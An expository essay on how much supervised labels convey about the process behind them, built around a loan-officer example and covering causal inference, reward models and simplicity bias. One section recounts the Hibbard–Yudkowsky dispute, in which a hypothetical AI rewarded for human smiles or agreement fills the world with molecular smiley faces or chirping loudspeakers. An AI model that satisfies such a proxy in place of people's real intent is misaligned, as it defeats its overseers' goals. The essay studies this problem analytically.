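# Whether supervised learning on human labels can transmit the process that produced the labels

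## Labels, labellers and what could be passed on

In supervised learning, a program learns from examples that come with answers, often supplied by people. A radiologist marks each scan as healthy or diseased, or a moderator marks each post as acceptable or not, and the program adjusts itself until its marks agree with theirs. Something clearly passes from the person to the program, but it is harder to say what, because the program receives only the person's answer and not its causes, which include what she saw, knew, wanted and got wrong.

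Suppose a loan officer approves every applicant who earns more than £30,000 a year and rejects everyone else. The bank records each applicant's income and age, along with the officer's decision. In these records, nearly all applicants over forty earn more than £30,000, and nearly all younger applicants earn less. The bank then trains a program on the records so that it can handle applications without the officer.

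The officer is the labeller, each of her decisions is a label, and the program is the learner. The labelling process is everything that causes her decisions. Hers is short enough to write on a card, so a bank would do better to write it down than to train a program on her decisions. People use supervised learning when nobody can write the process down, as with the process by which a radiologist sees a tumour. The officer is a useful case because her process is fully known, so anyone can check how much of it the program acquires.

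Training picks one rule out of a large family of possible rules. Write xᵢ for the i-th file, yᵢ for the label on it, f for a candidate rule, and L for a measure of how bad it is to answer f(xᵢ) when the label was yᵢ. With n files, the learner looks for the f that makes this quantity as small as possible:

(1/n) · [ L(f(x₁), y₁) + L(f(x₂), y₂) + … + L(f(xₙ), yₙ) ]

This is the average error over the examples. In the simplest version, L is 0 when the rule and the label agree and 1 when they differ, so the average is the share of files that the rule gets wrong. Practical systems mostly use a smoother measure, which assigns a larger error to a confident wrong answer than to a less confident one. An algorithm calculates how the average would change if each adjustable number in the program moved slightly, shifts each number in the direction that lowers the average, and repeats this many times.

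The error is calculated from the files and the labels, without the officer's reason. Suppose that in all but 20 of 1,000 files, the applicants over forty are the ones who earn over £30,000. The rule "approve anyone who earns over £30,000" then has an average error of 0, and the rule "approve anyone over forty" has an average error of 0.02. The second rule is an excellent imitation of the officer by ordinary standards. Engineers commonly hold back some of the examples to test the finished program, but this would not expose the age rule, because files from the same cabinet have the same pattern and it would again score about 98%. Only the few exceptions distinguish the two rules, and we can calculate how much evidence they provide.

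### Three levels of transmission

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether age matters to the officer. Her decisions on young applicants will mislead him, because she refused nearly all of them for earning too little. He needs an intervention, which changes one cause of the outcome while keeping the other causes fixed. He can take the file of a 52-year-old on £45,000, change the age to 25, leave the income alone and hand the file back to her. The officer still approves the application, but applying the age rule now leads to a refusal.

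Statisticians have a notation for the difference. P(approve | age = 25) is the share of approvals among applicants aged 25, which is close to zero in these files. P(approve | do(age = 25)) is the share of approvals there would be if somebody set the age on every file to 25 and changed nothing else. For the officer, this equals her ordinary approval rate, because age plays no part in her decisions. For the age rule, both quantities are zero. We can calculate the first quantity by counting files, but the second requires an experiment or an assumption about what causes what.

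"The learner has picked up how the labeller decides" might mean at least three things. The weakest is *matching answers in training conditions*, where the learner and labeller agree on inputs like those in the training data, with features occurring in their usual combinations. A more demanding meaning is *matching answers under intervention*, where they still agree when someone deliberately changes a feature of the input and holds the rest fixed. The most demanding is *matching computation*, where the learner reaches its answers by the same steps as the labeller.

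The age rule matches the officer's answers in training conditions but fails under intervention. If an applicant's age is moved across the forty line, the rule's answer changes and the officer's does not. Moving the applicant's income across the £30,000 line changes only the officer's answer. Age is a proxy feature, meaning that it correlates with the label in the training data but did not cause the labeller's answer. Whether the failure matters depends on where the bank uses the program. With the same kind of applicants as before, it will be wrong on about one application in fifty. If the bank opens a branch next to a software firm full of well-paid 28-year-olds, it will refuse most of the people the officer would have approved, and the bank could not have foreseen this from the training error.

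Whether a learner matches a labeller under intervention depends on which features are changed. A learner might agree with the officer however the age changes but disagree with her when the postcode changes, so a claim that the two match under intervention is incomplete unless it specifies which features were varied.

Even agreement under every possible change to the file would not settle the third level. For example, the officer might add up twelve monthly payslips and compare the total with £30,000, while a program averages them and compares the result with £2,500. The two would agree on every possible file but perform different steps. This hardly matters to a bank, and one could fairly object that the steps differ only under an overly detailed description. The difference matters more when nobody can test the inputs in question, because shared steps would then be one of the few reasons to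 expect the same answers.

The trainer does not always want the model to learn more of the labelling process. If the officer misreads figures late on Friday afternoons because she is tired, her tiredness is part of that process, and a perfect copy would include it.

### Categories, demonstrations and comparisons

The officer's labels are categories, which means she picks each answer from a fixed list, in this case a list of two. Ratings on a scale are similar. In a demonstration, the person does the task herself and the label is what she did, such as a driver's steering angle at each moment or a written reply to a question. Developers of language models use written demonstrations for fine-tuning, which means further training a pretrained model (one that has already learned from a very large body of text) on a smaller, chosen set of examples. At each point in the reply, the input is the text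 so far and the label is the next word the person wrote, so the formula for average error still applies. Here L increases as the model gives that word a lower probability.

A labeller making a comparison sees two outputs and marks the better one. In Google Cloud's *About preference tuning for Gemini models*, a guide for customers who want to adjust Google's models, each example has a prompt and two responses, one marked as preferred and the other as dispreferred. Google Cloud recommends this format for subjective preferences that are hard to define with specific labels. That is reasonable enough, since most people could say which of two condolence letters is kinder, though few could define kindness or score either letter.

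But a bare comparison yields no score, and for many purposes developers want one. The usual bridge is a formula that the statisticians Ralph Bradley and Milton Terry published in 1952. It supposes that each output has a score r, and that the chance of a labeller preferring output a to output b depends only on the gap between their scores:

P(a preferred to b) = 1 / (1 + exp(−(r(a) − r(b))))

With equal scores the probability is one half. If a's score is higher by 1, the probability is about 0.73, and if it is higher by 3, about 0.95. Adding ten to every score does not change these probabilities, so the scores have no natural zero.

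A reward model learns such scores from human comparisons. It takes in a prompt and an output and returns a number. For each comparison, training uses the two outputs' numbers in the formula to calculate the probability of the labeller's actual choice. The penalty is the negative logarithm of that probability. It is about 0.13 if the model scored the labeller's choice 2 points above the alternative, and about 2.13 if it scored the choice 2 points below. The average penalty over all the comparisons is again the quantity from the loan office, with a different L. The trained reward model can score outputs that no person has looked at, and developers use those scores as the reward in reinforcement learning, a form of training in which a system tries things out and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned a high reward.

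The formula also assumes that every choice a person makes comes from one underlying score plus chance. If labellers tend to pick the longer answer because length looks like effort, the formula has no separate term for that habit, so it becomes part of r. The loan officer's problem can also recur. If the better answers in the data also happened to be longer, a reward model that scored length would reproduce most of the choices of labellers who never cared about length.

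### Where people still label

This later stage of training now uses other signals alongside human labels. In AI feedback, a model compares the outputs, usually under written instructions. In automatically checked tasks, a program decides whether the output is right, for instance by running tests on code. These alternatives raise the question of whether human labellers are obsolete.

Documents that developers published in 2026, some of them summaries of training content under the European Union's AI Act, suggest that they still use human preference data. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5, its July 2026 model, describes how the company engages crowd workers through data-work platforms for preference selection, safety evaluation and adversarial testing (trying to provoke bad behaviour). Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for the same model lists preference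 data for reinforcement learning, and chats that users flag with the thumbs buttons may also enter training. Google's summary (2026) lists human-preference data alongside instruction-tuning and reinforcement-learning data, in the same words as Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Model Card* of November 2025.

According to OpenAI's *Public Summary of Training Content for GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the company and its vendors create training data themselves, and experienced professionals helped produce examples of real knowledge work. Interactions in ChatGPT and Codex, its coding product, may also be used for training, depending on users' settings. The summary does not mention comparisons, but it lists three earlier OpenAI models, GPT-5.6, GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4, as sources of synthetic data.

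Neither Anthropic's training summary nor OpenAI's states how much of the labelling people did, and "preference data" could include a model's preferences. Counting only the labels people gave directly would understate the human part, since people also write the instructions that an AI judge follows and the tests that a checking program runs. In *AI alignment is a human problem*, a paper from the UK's AI Security Institute, Voudouris, Roberts-Gaal and colleagues argue that human judgements are critical at every stage of this training, from curating data to overseeing finished systems, and that researchers have done remarkably little to examine the cognitive and social properties of those judgements.

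### Hibbard, Yudkowsky and the smiley faces

The worry that labels might convey too little about the labeller to a machine entered the discussion of AI safety through a dispute about smiling. In *Super-intelligent Machines*, a column for the magazine *Computer Graphics*, Bill Hibbard (2001) asked how people could live safely with machines far more intelligent than themselves. He did not trust laws like those Isaac Asimov wrote for his fictional robots, because laws are ambiguous and somebody has to judge how they apply. He proposed instead to give the machines an emotion, love for all humans, in two steps. Fairly simple machines would first learn to recognise happiness and unhappiness in faces, voices and body language. Engineers would then hard-wire what those machines had learned into more intelligent machines as their basic values, so that human happiness reinforced whatever behaviour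 led to it. Hibbard saw some of the dangers, noting that a machine that maximised average happiness might be rewarded for the deaths of unhappy people.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, who worked on AI risk at the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, thought the plan would be fatal. By May 2003 he had objected, in a message quoted in Hibbard's (2003) answer, that vast numbers of tiny mannequins would satisfy such a machine as well as people would, and that the plan would appear to work until the machine had the power to make them. The objection became famous in the form given in Yudkowsky (2008), *Artificial intelligence as a positive and negative factor in global risk*, where the machine fills the galaxy with molecular pictures of smiley faces. Yudkowsky had circulated a draft of that chapter in 2006, and Hibbard replied to it two years before the chapter was published.

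Yudkowsky tells a story about tanks alongside the smiley faces example. Army researchers take 200 photographs of woodland, half of them with camouflaged tanks, and train a neural network on 100. It classifies the other 100 perfectly. The Pentagon then runs its own tests, and the network does no better than chance. The tank photographs were taken on cloudy days and the others on sunny days, so the network had learned to recognize the weather. Yudkowsky concedes that the story may be apocryphal and that he could find no first-hand report. It therefore carries no weight as evidence, but the arithmetic of the age rule is enough to establish the same point. Testing on the held-back photographs misses the error for the same reason as testing on the held-back files.

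Hibbard (2006) answered on a mailing list that he had never proposed using the sort of network the army used, and that a superintelligence would recognise human expressions better than any human does and would "certainly not be fooled" by molecular smiley faces. In *Reply to AIRisk*, a summary of the dispute, Hibbard (2006) went further and argued that Yudkowsky had contradicted himself by describing a machine intelligent enough to control the galaxy but too stupid to tell a smiley face from a human face.

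Yudkowsky's best contribution to the exchange was to show why this charge isn't decisive. *Magical Categories* (2008) separates two abilities that Hibbard had treated as one. A computer can tell two pictures apart simply by checking whether their pixels are equal. To classify them, it also needs a boundary between the categories, which the pictures don't contain. Yudkowsky imagines a training set of three smiles marked positive and eight other pictures (frowns, cats, a boat, a car) marked negative. Later the machine meets galaxies, nanofactories and molecular smiley faces. A rule that counts the smiley faces as smiles and a rule that excludes them both fit all eleven labels. A machine could therefore distinguish a face from a smiley face perfectly and still put them in the same category.

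In his first answer to Hibbard, Yudkowsky (2006) also explains why the missing labels are likely to stay missing: a young and weak system cannot cover anything in molecular faces, so nobody has a chance to label such a case "not a smile", and by the time the system can do it, it is too late to correct the machine. The loan files contained at least a few young high earners, but here there are no examples of molecular faces labelled "not a smile".

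According to the essay, the examples in supervised learning "project a shadow of the causal process that generated the labels". One of its cases goes further than the loan office example. A labeller marks pictures of people in ancient Greece as living or dead, and the learner is then asked about a patient whose body breathes on life support after much of her brain has been destroyed. The labeller would draw on certain considerations if she were asked about the patient, but none of them influenced her labels for the Greeks. If that is right, part of what would cause her future answers is absent from the data, however carefully anyone studies it.

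Ten days after his first message, Hibbard (2006) made a better argument than the charge of contradiction. He wrote that people agree closely about what counts as a human being, and that they know what they mean by their words because of this agreement. He argued that a sufficiently intelligent mind will learn to classify as people do if agreement with people reinforces its classifications. He accepted Yudkowsky's correction that he should speak of classifying as humans do, not of recognising. By then he had also replaced the hard-wired recogniser of 2001 with one that kept learning from people's agreement. Yudkowsky replied that this only moved the difficulty, because the machine must also learn the category "agreement" from examples, and might count tiny loudspeakers chirping approval as agreement.

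I̶t seems that each of them had hold of something.

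## What a set of labels can determine

Hibbard hoped that a machine trained to agree with people would learn their categories, and Yudkowsky objected with cases that no label covers. Under some conditions, a learner can achieve a strong form of what Hibbard hoped for. Given enough labels, it can predict what the labeller would answer even after someone edits the input. The short proof of this result also shows why the result does not cover Yudkowsky's cases.

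### When labels are enough

Write the label as

Y = f(X, U)

Here X is the recorded input, U is everything else that affects the label, and f is whatever turns X and U into the label. For the loan officer, X is the income and age on the file, and U might include her tiredness or something the applicant said at the counter. So far this assumes nothing, because U can include anything X leaves out.

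An intervention sets X to a chosen value x and leaves U alone. The answer is then f(x, U), and the chance of a particular answer y is

P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = P(f(x, U) = y)

The bank's records instead give

P(Y = y | X = x) = P(f(x, U) = y | X = x)

The two right-hand sides differ only in the condition X = x. If U is independent of X, learning that X = x does not change the chances of any value of U. The condition then makes no difference, and

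P(Y = y | do(X = x)) = P(Y = y | X = x)

For each x in the records, an analyst can estimate the right-hand side by counting, and with unlimited records the estimate becomes exact.

Suppose tiredness makes the officer reverse one decision in ten. If files reach her in random order, her recorded approval rate for applicants on £45,000 is 90%, and a file that an auditor edits to show £45,000 also has a 90% chance of approval. But if a clerk saves the highest earners for Friday afternoon, when the officer is most tired, her recorded approval rate for them is lower than the rate an auditor would find by editing files from the whole week to show the same incomes.

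The derivation depends on four conditions, one of which is that the training inputs cover the inputs of interest. If every applicant over forty earned more than £30,000 and every younger applicant earned less, the bank would have no record of a young high earner, and a million more files of the same kind would not supply one. Molecular smiley faces are an extreme case of the same gap. *Generalization in anti-causal learning* (Kilbertus, Parascandolo and Schölkopf, 2018) uses the statistician Vladimir Vapnik's distinction between imitating a mechanism on the inputs that occur and identifying the mechanism. Anyone who expects a trained system to work on inputs unlike its training data assumes identification, which the paper calls an "intuitive belief". The labels alone cannot justify that assumption, because what a learner does on inputs outside the training data's coverage depends on its inductive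 bias.

There must also be no missing causes that make U depend on X, such as a referral that both brings in richer applicants and inclines the officer to approve them.

The labels must mean what the trainer wants them to mean. The derivation concerns the answer a person gave, and a learner can match that answer perfectly while missing the purpose of the question. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) gives the example of coders labelling political speeches as pro-immigration. The coders might use that label only for speeches that both value immigrants and favour looser policies, while the researchers who hired them had another definition in mind. Collecting more labels would then specify the coders' definition more precisely without bringing the researchers closer to the one they intended.

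Finally, the labeller must be stable, so that f stays the same throughout. If the officer raises her threshold from £30,000 to £35,000 halfway through the year, she will have approved about half of that year's applicants on £32,000. A learner that reproduced this rate would match her neither before nor after the change. In *On Causal and Anticausal Learning*, Schölkopf, Janzing and colleagues (2012) make a related assumption, that the mechanism turning causes into effects contains no information about how often the causes occur. They find this plausible for natural mechanisms, such as the splicing of genetic sequences. It may be less plausible for people, because the cases they see may affect how they judge later ones. After a week of wealthy applicants, an officer could start to consider £31,000 too low.

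Under some assumptions, comparisons can determine the difference between two responses' scores. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar (2025), in *Preference Learning for AI Alignment*, treat each prompt and pair of responses as something a researcher assigns to a person, like a drug in a trial. They assume that the recorded choice is the one the person would make if assigned that pair, that no unrecorded factor influences both the assignment and the choice, and that every combination of prompt and responses has some chance of occurring. The share of people who chose response a over response b in the data then equals the share who would choose it if a researcher assigned them the pair. Under the Bradley–Terry formula, this share determines the difference between the two scores.

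Text cannot realistically meet the requirement about combinations, because almost no exchange occurs twice. Kobalczyk and van der Schaar therefore assume only that a manageable number of features, such as topic, tone and length, capture everything in the text that affects the reward, and that every combination of these features occurs. A reward model can then score a new text based on earlier texts with the same features. But the problem from the loan office example returns. If work-related prompts always draw formal replies, nobody can tell from the data whether people like formality or merely like good answers about work. Researchers usually have little control over which combinations appear, because the people who judge the replies also write the prompts.

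Even if all four conditions hold and every possible input occurs, the equation fixes only how often the labeller gives each answer to each input, and different procedures can produce the same frequencies. For example, an officer who approves half of all applicants, whatever their files contain, might toss a coin for each one and approve on heads. Or she might approve people over forty on heads and younger people on tails. Both procedures approve half of the applicants of every age, before and after any edit to the files. But given the same toss, changing an applicant's age from 39 to 41 would reverse the decision under the second procedure and not under the first. More generally, Schölkopf and colleagues point out that the unrecorded factors could switch among arbitrarily different functions, which makes f hard to recover from data.

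### Why records alone leave interventions open

The derivation relied mainly on the assumption that U is independent of X. Without this assumption, two labellers can produce identical records but respond quite differently to an intervention.

At one bank, half of the files have a tick in a box marked "guarantor", and the officer approves exactly those. At another bank, the officer never looks at the box. For half of the applicants, a manager phones ahead, which prompts a clerk to tick the box and the officer to approve the file. Both banks have the same records, with half of the files ticked and exactly those approved. If an auditor now ticks every box, the first officer approves everyone and the second still approves half.

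*Uncertainty Quantification and Causal Considerations for Off-Policy Decision Making* (2025) proves that, without further assumptions, observed data cannot determine what would happen if every case received a treatment that some did not. Nobody observed what the treatment would have done to the untreated cases, so a theorist can keep every observed outcome, invent different outcomes for the unobserved ones, and arrive at a second account that fits the data equally well but predicts a different result from treating everyone. Bareinboim and colleagues went further, proving that for almost all causal models, observational data are not enough to answer some questions about interventions. *An Introduction to Causal Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies their theorem to sequences of decisions.

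This doesn't contradict the favourable case. There, the bank cannot learn from the records that U is independent of X, but knows it from another source, such as a rule that assigns files to officers by lottery.

Researchers on causation commonly sort causal questions into three levels, which *A Topological Perspective on Causal Inference* (2021) lists as observational, interventional and counterfactual. Answers at a higher level determine the answers at the levels below it, but the reverse is generally not true. The coin-tossing officers' two procedures agree on every observation and on the results of every edit, and differ only on the counterfactual question of what would have happened to one particular application. Even procedures that agree on every counterfactual question can compute differently. For example, adding up payslips and averaging them lead to the same answer to every counterfactual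 question about income.

### Labels caused by inputs and inputs caused by labels

Writing Y = f(X, U) also assumes that the input comes first and the label follows from it. That is true when a loan officer reads a file and makes a decision, but not for every dataset used to train a classifier. Schölkopf and colleagues give the example of handwritten digits, where a person intends to write a 7 and then produces the image, so the label "7" is a cause of the image. They call prediction from cause to effect *causal* learning and prediction from effect to cause *anticausal* learning.

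Castro, Walker and Glocker (2020), in *Causality matters in medical imaging*, suggest asking whether the label would have been different if someone had edited the image beforehand. A dermatologist who labels a photograph of a mole "benign" or "suspicious" might well choose a different label after the edit, so the image causes her label. A biopsy result would stay the same, because the pathologist examines tissue from the patient. The disease causes both the biopsy result and the look of the mole, and Castro and colleagues treat the result as a proxy for the disease.

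For the dermatologist's labels, P(Y | do(X = x)) can equal P(Y | X = x). For the biopsy results, P(Y | do(X = x)) equals P(Y), because retouching a photograph does not change whether the patient has cancer. A network trained on biopsy results should still change its estimate when it receives a different photograph, since appearance is evidence of disease. But its estimate also changes when someone retouches the photograph, even though the biopsy result would not, and more data will not remove this mismatch.

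The direction also matters when the mix of cases changes. Suppose a ragged outline appears on 80% of melanomas and 10% of harmless moles. In a specialist clinic where half of the moles are melanomas, about 89% of those with a ragged outline are cancerous. In a general practice where 5% are melanomas, the figure is about 30%. The disease looks the same in both places, but P(cancer | ragged outline) is two thirds lower in the general practice. If the labels had come from a dermatologist who marks every ragged outline "suspicious", P("suspicious" | ragged outline) would be 100% in both. Azizzadenesheli, Yang and colleagues (2019) set out the standard names for these situations in *Regularized Learning for Domain Adaptation under Label Shifts*. In *covariate shift*, the frequencies of the inputs change but P(Y | X) stays the same, while in *label shift*, the frequencies of the labels change but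 P(X | Y) stays the same.

So labels that a person produces by looking at the input are better for transmitting her answers to a new setting, provided she does not change how she labels there. A dermatologist who knows that melanoma is rare in general practice may become less willing to label a lesion "suspicious" in that setting, so the same lesion could get a different label. Schölkopf and colleagues warn that, with finite data, a learner may have chosen a simple rule that fits well where training inputs were common and badly where the new inputs are common, even when P(Y | X) stays the same.

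It can be hard to tell from a dataset whether the text or the label came first. Lyu and Jin (2023), in *Psychologically-Inspired Causal Prompts*, distinguish three ways a review can get its rating. The customer may choose a rating and then write a review to justify it, the customer may write the review first and base the rating on it, or an outside annotator may infer from the text what the customer felt. All three produce the same form of data, a review paired with a rating. Question answering has the same ambiguity. Annotators for SQuAD started from a passage and wrote questions about it, so the answer came first, whereas annotators for Natural Questions answered search queries that people had already typed. Jin, von Kügelgen and colleagues (2021), who give this example in *Causal Direction of Data Collection Matters*, recommend that anyone collecting language data record which part came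 first.

This theory can be tested with semi-supervised learning, in which a learner gets a few labelled inputs and many unlabelled ones. If the labeller's rule contains no information about how often different inputs occur, then unlabelled inputs contain no information about her rule. Unlabelled inputs should therefore help on anticausal tasks and do little on causal ones. Schölkopf and colleagues sorted published results by causal direction. Unlabelled data reduced the error on all seven regression datasets they judged anticausal, but usually made little improvement on the nine they judged causal. Jin and colleagues did the same for language tasks and found an average gain of 0.04 points in 55 causal cases and 1.70 points in 50 anticausal ones. They also looked at adapting a model to a new domain, where causal tasks should do better because the labelling rule carries over. The average gain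 was 5.18 points in 22 causal cases and 1.26 points in 11 anticausal ones.

These averages should be read with caution, because the researchers used judgement to classify the tasks and the gains on causal tasks varied widely (a standard deviation of 4.23 points for the unlabelled data). Jin and colleagues also note that uneven research effort and selective publication could have widened the difference. Still, the pattern agrees with the argument. The bank could learn a good deal about its applicants from a thousand applications that the loan officer never decided, but it would learn nothing about her. Pretraining on text is a less clear case, because text contains many human judgements, which are labels of a sort.

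### Testing a rule on files that hardly ever occur

Coverage is usually partial. In the loan records, for example, young high earners are rare but not absent. In *Supervising Feature Influence*, Sen, Mardziel and colleagues (2018) studied how far sparse coverage lets a learner use the wrong features. Their running example is also a lender whose applicants' age and income are correlated.

They measure the influence of a feature on a rule as follows. Take a file at random and note the rule's answer. Replace the one feature with a value picked at random from the feature's overall distribution, ignoring the rest of the file, and see whether the answer changes. The influence is the probability that it does:

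influence of feature j on rule h = P(h(X) ≠ h(X with j redrawn))

Suppose that half of the loan office's applicants earn over £30,000, half are over forty, and the two features agree in 98% of the records. Then 49% of applicants are older high earners, 49% are younger low earners, 1% are younger high earners and 1% are older low earners. Redrawing either feature breaks the link between them, so each combination makes up a quarter of the altered files. Four rules agree with the officer on the common files and differ from one another only on the rare ones.

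| Rule: approve if the applicant… | Error on the records | Error once income and age are independent | Influence of income | Influence of age |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| earns over £30,000 (the officer's rule) | 0% | 0% | 0.5 | 0 |
| is over forty | 2% | 50% | 0 | 0.5 |
| meets both tests | 1% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| meets either test | 1% | 25% | 0.25 | 0.25 |

When income and age are no longer correlated, the age rule is no more accurate than a coin toss. A developer who would accept 98% accuracy has no reason to reject any rule in the table.

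The rare files carry strong evidence about which rule the officer uses. If she is consistent, her approval of a single young high earner refutes the age rule. If she makes random errors on 5% of files, one decision on a rare file that matches the income rule favours that rule over the age rule by 19 to 1, and two such decisions favour it by 361 to 1. Unlimited labels would therefore identify her rule, as the favourable case requires. A small sample might not, since 100 files have about a 13% chance of containing no young high earners or older low earners. The evidence also helps only if training gives weight to the last two percentage points of accuracy.

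Sen and colleagues prove a general version of the problem. Their first theorem applies to any set of unusual inputs that makes up at most a share ε of the training distribution. Let γ be the probability that a random file starts outside this set and lands inside it when someone redraws the feature. Then for any rule h, there are two rules that each differ from h on at most a share ε of training inputs, one giving the feature an influence of at least γ/2 and the other an influence of at most 1 − γ/2.

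The proof constructs a new rule that keeps h's answers outside the unusual set and chooses the answer to each input inside it by a coin toss. The new rule can differ from h only inside the set, so the difference is at most ε. In the share γ of cases where a file moves from outside the set to inside, the answer after the move is a coin toss, so it differs from the answer before the move with probability 1/2. The influence averaged over all possible tosses is therefore at least γ/2, so at least one set of tosses gives a rule with influence of at least γ/2. Counting the cases where the answer stays the same gives the other bound.

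For the loan office, let the unusual set be the files on which income and age disagree, which gives ε = 0.02. A file starts outside the set with probability 0.98, and redrawing income then moves it inside with probability one half, so γ = 0.49. Every rule therefore has a nearby rule on which income has an influence of at least 0.245, and one on which its influence is at most 0.755.

The theorem guarantees less than the paper's own summary of it, which says that a high influence can be lowered and a low one raised. The officer's rule gives income an influence of 0.5, which already meets both of the theorem's requirements, so the theorem does not show that any rule close to hers behaves differently. The table shows that some do, since the influence of income ranges from 0 to 0.5 among rules that fit at least 98% of the records. The theorem is more useful for the age rule, which gives income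 no influence, because it guarantees that a rule close to it does use income.

Their second theorem states that if two rules disagree on at most a share ε₁ of the training inputs and at most a share ε₂ of the inputs with a feature redrawn, the feature's influence on one rule differs from its influence on the other by at most ε₁ + ε₂. When the rules agree on an input both before and after the redraw, either both answers change or neither does, so a difference can arise only where the rules disagree before or after it. The officer's rule and the age rule disagree on 0.02 of the records and on 0.50 of the files with income redrawn, so the bound is 0.52, and the actual difference in the influence of income is 0.5.

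Two rules can give different answers even when income and age have the same influences in both. A rule that approved exactly the people the officer refuses would give income and age the same influences as her rule does. Matching influences are therefore a useful sign only when the answers also match.

The second theorem suggests fixing this by asking the labeller about the redrawn files. In what Sen and colleagues call counterfactual active learning, a developer trains a classifier and calculates each feature's influence, and an auditor picks a feature whose influence looks suspicious. The developer then makes a batch of files with that feature redrawn, has the labeller label them, adds them to the training data and retrains the classifier. At the loan office, an auditor who noticed the influence of age would have the officer decide on files with scrambled ages. A quarter of those files would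 be for young high earners, compared with 1% of the original records.

Sen and colleagues tested this on three datasets about income, arrest history and loan repayment. A trained model stood in for the labeller. To create misleading correlations, they deleted all the cases in a randomly chosen region of the data and trained a second model on part of what was left. Each run had twenty rounds of 200 new labels, and they averaged the results over fifty runs. When the auditor always chose the feature whose influence on the second model differed most from its influence on the labeller, the second model's influences moved close to the labeller's. Choosing features at random also worked, though generally more slowly. As a control, they added new labels for ordinary cases from the same restricted data, which barely changed the influences. With the redrawn cases, the error on ordinary cases did not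 rise, and the error on the full data, including the kinds of case they had deleted, fell.

The control shows that the gain came from the kind of question and not from the number of answers. But the stand-in labeller made the test easy. It used only the recorded features, always gave the same answer to the same case, and was correct by definition, so three of the four conditions held automatically and only coverage was in doubt. The auditor who always picked the best feature also needed to know how much each feature truly influenced the labeller, which is much of what a real auditor would be trying to find out. Sen and colleagues also acknowledge that they assume the labeller can answer every question with equal certainty and at equal cost. Redrawing one feature at a time can produce impossible cases, such as a 19-year-old with thirty years of mortgage payments, and it isn't clear how informative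 an officer's judgement of them would be.

### Many labels on the same input

A trainer who cannot ask about edited inputs might ask more questions about ordinary ones. For each applicant, the officer could decide whether to approve the loan and also set an interest rate, a maximum loan and a repayment period. If all these answers depend on the same few underlying factors, together they might reveal those factors. *Towards efficient representation identification in supervised learning* (Ahuja, Mahajan and colleagues, 2022) shows when this succeeds.

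They suppose that a list of d hidden factors, Z, generates both the input and the labels. The input is X = g(Z), where g scrambles the factors without losing any information, much as the shape and colour of an object determine the pixels of its picture. Each input has k labels, and each label is a weighted sum of the factors plus noise:

Y = ΓZ + N

Here Γ is the table of weights and N is noise that averages zero and is independent of the factors. Earlier work mostly assumed that the labels cause the factors. Ahuja and colleagues instead assumed that the factors cause the labels, because this suits data that a person labels based on what she sees. They also assumed that the factors are independent of one another and that none has a Gaussian (bell-shaped) distribution.

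The learner computes d internal numbers from the input and predicts each label as a weighted sum of them. Training minimises the usual average error while requiring the internal numbers to be independent of one another. If there are as many labels as hidden factors, and no label's weights are redundant, the learner recovers the factors, one per internal number, but not their order or scale.

In this result, a learner that predicts the labels as well as possible must have internal numbers that are weighted sums of the true factors. Many sets of weighted sums would predict equally well, so good prediction alone does not identify the factors. Requiring the internal numbers to be independent of each other excludes mixtures of the factors, because mixtures of independent factors are generally not independent. This would not work for Gaussian factors, because some mixtures of independent Gaussian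 factors are also independent.

Ahuja and colleagues also prove that one label can be enough under strong assumptions. The weighted factors must all have the same distribution, and the logarithm of that distribution's density must be a polynomial whose degree grows with the number of factors. The proof also restricts which functions the learner may consider.

The experiments used artificial data with 16, 24 or 50 factors. The number of labels ranged from half the number of factors to the same number. To approximate the ideal procedure, the researchers trained a network with ordinary training and then applied independent component analysis, a standard method for separating mixed signals, to its internal numbers. With numerical labels, this recovered the factors much better than ordinary training alone, even with half as many labels as factors. With yes-or-no labels the improvement was smaller,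 and with 50 factors it disappeared. The methods predicted the labels about equally well in all these comparisons, so nobody could have told from their accuracy which network's internal numbers corresponded to the real factors.

If a labeller fits these assumptions, her labels would determine much about how she decides, including the relative weight she gives each factor in her different answers. They would not determine the order in which she considers the factors or the steps by which she combines them. The loan office does not fit the assumptions, because the factors must be independent and income and age agree in 98% of its files. Asking the officer any number of further questions about each file, such as what interest rate and repayment period to set, would not make the theorem apply.

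## How a learner chooses among rules that fit the labels

Suppose the bank's records contain no young high earners and no older low earners. The income rule and the age rule fit every label equally well, as do many other rules, but the trained program will still give an answer when a high-earning 28-year-old software engineer applies. That answer depends on the program's inductive bias, which comes partly from the form of the program and partly from the training algorithm. In a pretrained model, the bias also depends on what the model learned before it was trained on the officer's decisions, so it is easier to start with networks trained from scratch.

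### A preference for simple features

Neural networks tend to fit their training data with simple rules, a tendency called simplicity bias. Shah, Tamuly and colleagues (2020) thought "simple" had been too vague to test, so they defined it in *The Pitfalls of Simplicity Bias in Neural Networks*. They call one feature simpler than another if a boundary with fewer straight pieces gets the best accuracy the feature allows. For example, a bank that lends to everyone earning above £30,000 needs one cut in the range of incomes, while a bank that lends only to people earning between £30,000 and £60,000 needs two.

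They then built datasets in which several features could each predict the label perfectly. In one, every input was a list of 50 numbers. For one of the numbers, a single cut separated the two labels. For each of the other 49, the label alternated across five bands, so separating the labels took four cuts. After training, they shuffled some of the numbers between inputs to break their connection with the label. When they shuffled the simple feature, the networks did no better than guessing. Shuffling all 49 complex features at once had no effect on the networks' answers and almost none on their confidence. A network trained with 249 complex features and one simple feature still used only the simple one.

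The complex features were learnable. When Shah and colleagues removed the simple feature, networks trained on the same number of examples used the complex ones and reached 100% accuracy.

They found the same pattern with pictures. Each image joined a handwritten digit from the MNIST collection to a photograph from the CIFAR-10 collection. A zero always came with a car and a one with a truck. Four well-known types of image network learned to classify the images by the digit and ignored the vehicle, although one of them could tell the cars from the trucks with 95.4% accuracy when it could not rely on the digit.

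In the experiments so far, the competing rules were equally accurate. In another experiment, the simple feature predicted the label only 95% of the time, while each of the complex features, now with seven bands, still predicted it perfectly. Networks of six sizes still relied on the simple feature and got about 5% of new examples wrong, even after a search over the training settings. This is worse than the loan office, where one could at least hope that a learner would learn from the exceptions.

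Part of the explanation may be that networks represent easy features to some extent before training. Hermann and Lampinen (2020), in *What shapes feature representations?*, trained networks on an easy feature that predicted the label weakly and a hard one that predicted it well. Before training, they could read the easy feature from the networks' activations with about 75% accuracy, against 50% for guessing, but could not read the hard one. The networks learned the easy feature first and used it less as they learned the hard one, but their use of it never fell quite to zero. Training changes a network only in ways that lower its error, so a feature that removes most of the error early leaves little error to drive the network to learn others.

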